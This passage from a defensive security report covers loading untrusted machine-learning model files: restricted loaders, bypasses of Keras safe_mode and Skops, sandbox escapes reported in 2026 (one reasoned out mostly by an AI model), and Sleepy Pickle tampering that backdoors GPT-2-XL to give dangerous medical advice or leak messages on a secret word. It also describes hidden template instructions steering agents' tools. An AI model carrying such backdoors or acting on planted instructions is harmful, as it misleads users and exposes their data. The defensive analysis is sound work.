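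Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, tried to make restricted loading less inconvenient. Their loader, PickleBall, reads the source code of the library a model belongs to, works out which classes and functions a legitimate model of that kind needs, and permits only those. If a file refers to anything else, PickleBall substitutes an empty placeholder and raises an error only if the program later uses the placeholder, because many models contain leftover training records that nobody needs.

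They tested it on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones, of which 82 came from earlier searches of Hugging Face and two were their own.

| | Harmless models loaded | Malicious models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| `weights_only` | 157 of 252 (62.3%) | 84 of 84 |
| PickleBall | 201 of 252 (79.8%) | 84 of 84 |

Results varied sharply by library. `weights_only` loaded every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four, so a team can quickly check which group its library is in. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 were on YOLO object-detection models. PickleBall loaded 182 of the 189 models from outside the two YOLO libraries.

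PickleBall increased loading time by 2.6 per cent on average, with a median of 1.75 per cent. Kellas and colleagues measured this against the Python version of the pickle reader, which is slower than the C version programs normally use, so the true gap is probably wider. The median added time was under half a millisecond, so this hardly matters. Preparing the rules for a library takes 9 to 30 seconds and is done once per release.

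The malicious set contains known attacks, nearly all written either for loaders with no restrictions or to evade a scanner. It is therefore weak evidence of how well PickleBall would stop an attack designed to bypass it. PickleBall lets a file call 61 to 64 functions, though the benign models used only 2 to 11, and an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack and leave the question open.

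*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* examines the protections themselves and reports six ways past two of them. One is `safe_mode` in Keras, a deep-learning library. The other is in Skops, a format for sharing models from the library scikit-learn, which asks the user to approve any unfamiliar type before loading. Both Keras and Skops store a model's structure as JSON, which looks like plain data. But the software turns that JSON back into Python objects, and the checks on that step had gaps.

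Keras first restricted model files to referencing modules on a trusted list. The researchers then used functions from those modules to switch safe mode off. They also found that Keras silently ignored the safe mode setting for files in its older format. Keras 3.11.3 fixed the older-format flaw, and Skops 0.12.0 and 0.13.0 fixed the three flaws in Skops. Google's security team told the researchers that it would no longer treat `safe_mode` as a security boundary, because "models are code".

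Several weeks after the flaws became public, the researchers uploaded their six test files to Hugging Face with its permission. The site marked three as unsafe and gave one no final label, because a scan never finished. It marked two of the Skops files "Safe", though none of its scanners could read the format.

They also asked 53 practitioners how comfortable they would be running short loading scripts. Average comfort rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when a Keras script set `safe_mode=True`, and the number worried about hostile code fell from 44 to 8. The sample of volunteers was small and not random, but much of the reassurance seems to have come from the flag's name, and the same people would presumably see less need for a sandbox.

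### What a sandbox shares with the host

A system call is a program's request, such as to open a file, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in which component handles these requests.

| Boundary | What it shares with the host | What an escape takes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted loader | Everything the process has | A flaw in the loader | Refuses some honest models |
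| Container with a system-call filter | The host's kernel | A flaw in the kernel or the container software | Almost none |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel, plus the GPU driver if attached | A flaw in gVisor and usually another in the host | Slower system calls |
| MicroVM | The hypervisor and the host code behind its disk and network | A flaw in either | Memory and start-up time for a second kernel |

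A container is an ordinary set of processes with a restricted view of the machine. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* notes that the software which starts containers often runs as a privileged user and can make most system calls. A filter can block many of those calls from the program inside the container. It works well only if it permits just the calls the program needs, which is difficult to arrange when the program relies on very broad calls. GPU software is one example, because it sends many kinds of request to its driver through a single call, `ioctl`. According to gVisor's developers, any call the filter permits still goes to the same kernel that runs everything else.

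Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports one security company's count of 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published in 2026 by October. Most are presumably in drivers and features that a locked-down loader can't use. Exploiting one of the article's examples requires a network-administration privilege that `--cap-drop ALL` removes. Container software has flaws too. Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three in runC, the component that starts Docker's containers. PyTorch's documentation for TorchServe, a program that serves models, warns that loading an untrusted model archive in a container doesn't guarantee isolation, although PyTorch's general policy lists containers as a suitable sandbox.

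gVisor puts a second, much smaller kernel between the program and the host. It answers most system calls itself, in an ordinary process, and makes few requests to the real kernel. gVisor's *Security Model* gives the aim as protection against kernel bugs that hostile programs exploit. Its developers claim start-up times like those of a normal process, in gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, and that figure is theirs alone. In a post about running an image generator, gVisor (2023) argued that machine-learning programs lose little speed because they make few system calls. That fits serving better than conversion, which does little except read and write files. Even if gVisor doubled the time for a 70 GB model, though, the job would finish in ten minutes.

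A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Amazon's Firecracker runs them, and Kata Containers makes them look like containers. Researchers found ways out of these too in 2026:

- In October, Paulos Yibelo of pwn.ai showed a full escape from Firecracker, which iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* describes. The flaw was in the host kernel's handling of network packets from the virtual machine. Yibelo ran Firecracker as administrator, without the wrapper that normally restricts it. The AI model that did most of the reasoning cost under $700 in fees.
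- In July, another researcher escaped through KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. According to SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, most standard installations never use the faulty code, but hosts that let a virtual machine run further virtual machines do.
- In Kata Containers, a program with administrator rights inside the container could create links in the host's file system. OpenNET's *Уязвимость в Kata Containers, позволяющая обойти изоляцию контейнера* reports that version 3.31.0 fixed this.

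Each of these flaws depended on something the loader doesn't need. A microVM without a network interface sends no packets, so it should be unable to exploit the October flaw. A Kubernetes network policy may not give the same protection, because the host still has to receive a packet before dropping it. Running the loader as an ordinary user makes the Kata flaw harder to exploit, and turning off nested virtual machines avoids most of the risk from the KVM flaw. The hosts still need prompt updates. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports that the October fix entered the main Linux code on 14 October, and SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing their fixes at the end of the month.

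Flaws cost $700 each, so it makes sense to assume that a malicious file will eventually escape isolation and reach the node. The node should therefore run nothing but the loading step and hold nothing worth stealing.

### GPUs

Using a GPU weakens every one of these sandboxes, because the program inside has to reach the driver. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that gVisor passes the program's requests to the host's NVIDIA driver with very little intervention. This keeps GPU work fast but leaves driver flaws within the program's reach. gVisor's design note explicitly excludes any isolation between GPU workloads beyond what the driver and hardware provide. gVisor's *TPU Support* describes a similar limitation for Google's own AI chips.

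The software that connects containers to GPUs has had serious flaws. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes one in NVIDIA Container Toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, rated 9.0, that gave a malicious container full control of the host. Wiz concludes that containers shouldn't be the only barrier and should be backed up by virtual machines. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* records another flaw in the same toolkit, rated 8.5 and fixed in version 1.19.1.

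Exploiting the flaw that Wiz found required a hostile container image. A model file loaded in an organisation's own digest-pinned image could not have exploited it. The people at risk were those who ran a stranger's ready-made image to try out a model, which is a common practice.

Conversion avoids the problem of isolating GPU work, because copying tensors from one file to another needs no GPU. Serving a large model does need one, and Help Net Security's *NVIDIA puts GPU orchestration in community hands* (2026) reports that NVIDIA announced GPU support for Kata Containers in March 2026, so GPU work can now run inside a virtual machine in Kubernetes.

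### Weights that change during loading

Hostile code that finds no way out of the sandbox can still alter the weights before the loader saves them.

Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* demonstrated this in 2024 under the name Sleepy Pickle. Code in a pickle changes the model once it is in memory. In one test it altered a few of the weights of GPT-2-XL, an older language model, so that the model gave dangerous medical advice. The added code made the file less than 0.1 per cent larger. The weights on disk never change, so comparing them with a good copy does not reveal the attack.

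In the three-process design, conversion would make this temporary change permanent. The converted file would be well formed, with the right names and shapes, so it would pass the checker and the intake team would sign it.

Sleepy Pickle's code can also replace the model's functions instead of its weights. Trail of Bits used this form to collect users' messages and reveal them when someone typed a secret word. Converting the model to safetensors does stop this form, because a safetensors file can't store functions.

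The best protection against altered weights is to read the tensors without executing anything. A modern PyTorch weight file is a zip archive containing a small pickle, which lists each tensor's name, shape and position, and separate files that hold the raw numbers. A program can read the pickle's instructions as text, accept only those that describe tensors, and copy the numbers directly. No function is called, so no code can change a weight. This works only for files that hold a plain list of tensors, not whole Python objects.

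`weights_only` comes close to this, since it permits only a few known functions. If neither method can read a file, someone has to run the full loader and then compare the converted tensors with an independent source. That source may be a safetensors file from the publisher for the same version or, where possible, the raw numbers copied out of the archive. Some differences are harmless, because a converter may store the numbers at a different precision, and two names in the original may share one tensor that safetensors keeps only once. Any other difference is a reason to reject the model.

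Reading the original file without executing it and comparing it with the converted file shows only that the weights match the publisher's. An attacker who controls the whole repository can publish harmful weights to begin with. The comparison is most useful when the publisher is honest and someone else added malicious code, for example to a re-uploaded copy of a well-known model.

Trail of Bits also points out that any pickle a program loads, even one that isn't a model, can change another model in the same process. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of recent language models that came in safe formats with one extra pickle holding the training settings. The fetcher can skip that file.

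### When production still needs the publisher's code

Converting a model to a weights-only format removes the publisher's code from production only if the loading library has its own code for the architecture. As *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* observes, these formats shift trust from the weights file to the code that builds the model. For a new architecture, that code comes from the publisher's Python files, which run for as long as the model does.

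| | Isolating conversion | Isolating serving |
|---|---|---|
| How long it runs | Minutes, once per version | All the time |
| Network | None | Requests in, answers out |
| GPU | None | Usually needed |
| Private data within reach | None | Every user's messages |
| What hostile code can still do | Alter the weights | Alter any answer, and remember what it has read |

An isolated serving process should have no credentials and no way to open a connection. A separate gateway logs users in, fetches any documents from the company's databases and sends the model only text. The gateway holds the keys, and the publisher's code never runs there. This prevents the most damaging thefts, those of cloud and cluster credentials, and adds little more than a second service to maintain.

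Isolation doesn't make the code harmless. If the Sleepy Pickle function that collects messages ran in a process shared by several customers, it could return one customer's data to another through an ordinary reply, and a firewall would not detect this. Giving each customer a separate process limits the data the function could return, but each process needs its own copy of the model in GPU memory. For a 70 GB model and twenty customers, that is 1.4 terabytes, so few organisations will do it except with small models.

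It is often better to wait until the library supports the model's architecture. A team that needs the model sooner can read the publisher's Python files once, copy them into its own container image and treat them as its own software. The team then knows which code runs, and a later commit on the hub can't change it. PyTorch's policy also recommends distributing weights and code separately. However, the team has to maintain the copied code, and reviewing a few thousand lines from a research group may take days.

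### Harm that arrives with the answers

Isolating the loading step does not stop attacks that run no code at load time, so malicious chat templates and backdoored weights can reach production unchanged.

The damage then happens wherever the application uses the model's answer. Trail of Bits showed a summarising tool that added malicious links to its summaries. Running the model in a sealed microVM with no network would not have prevented this, because the reader clicks the link in their own browser. An application can remove links that weren't in the original document, and it should never pass a model's output to a database or a command line unchecked.

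Agents are the hardest case because they are built to act on the model's output. The model may run in a sandbox with no credentials while the agent's tools run on another machine with access to the user's mailbox and source code. If a hidden instruction in a template leads the model to request a command, the request leaves the sandbox as ordinary text, and the tool runs the command with its own permissions. The tool's permissions, like the loader's, should be limited to what the task requires.
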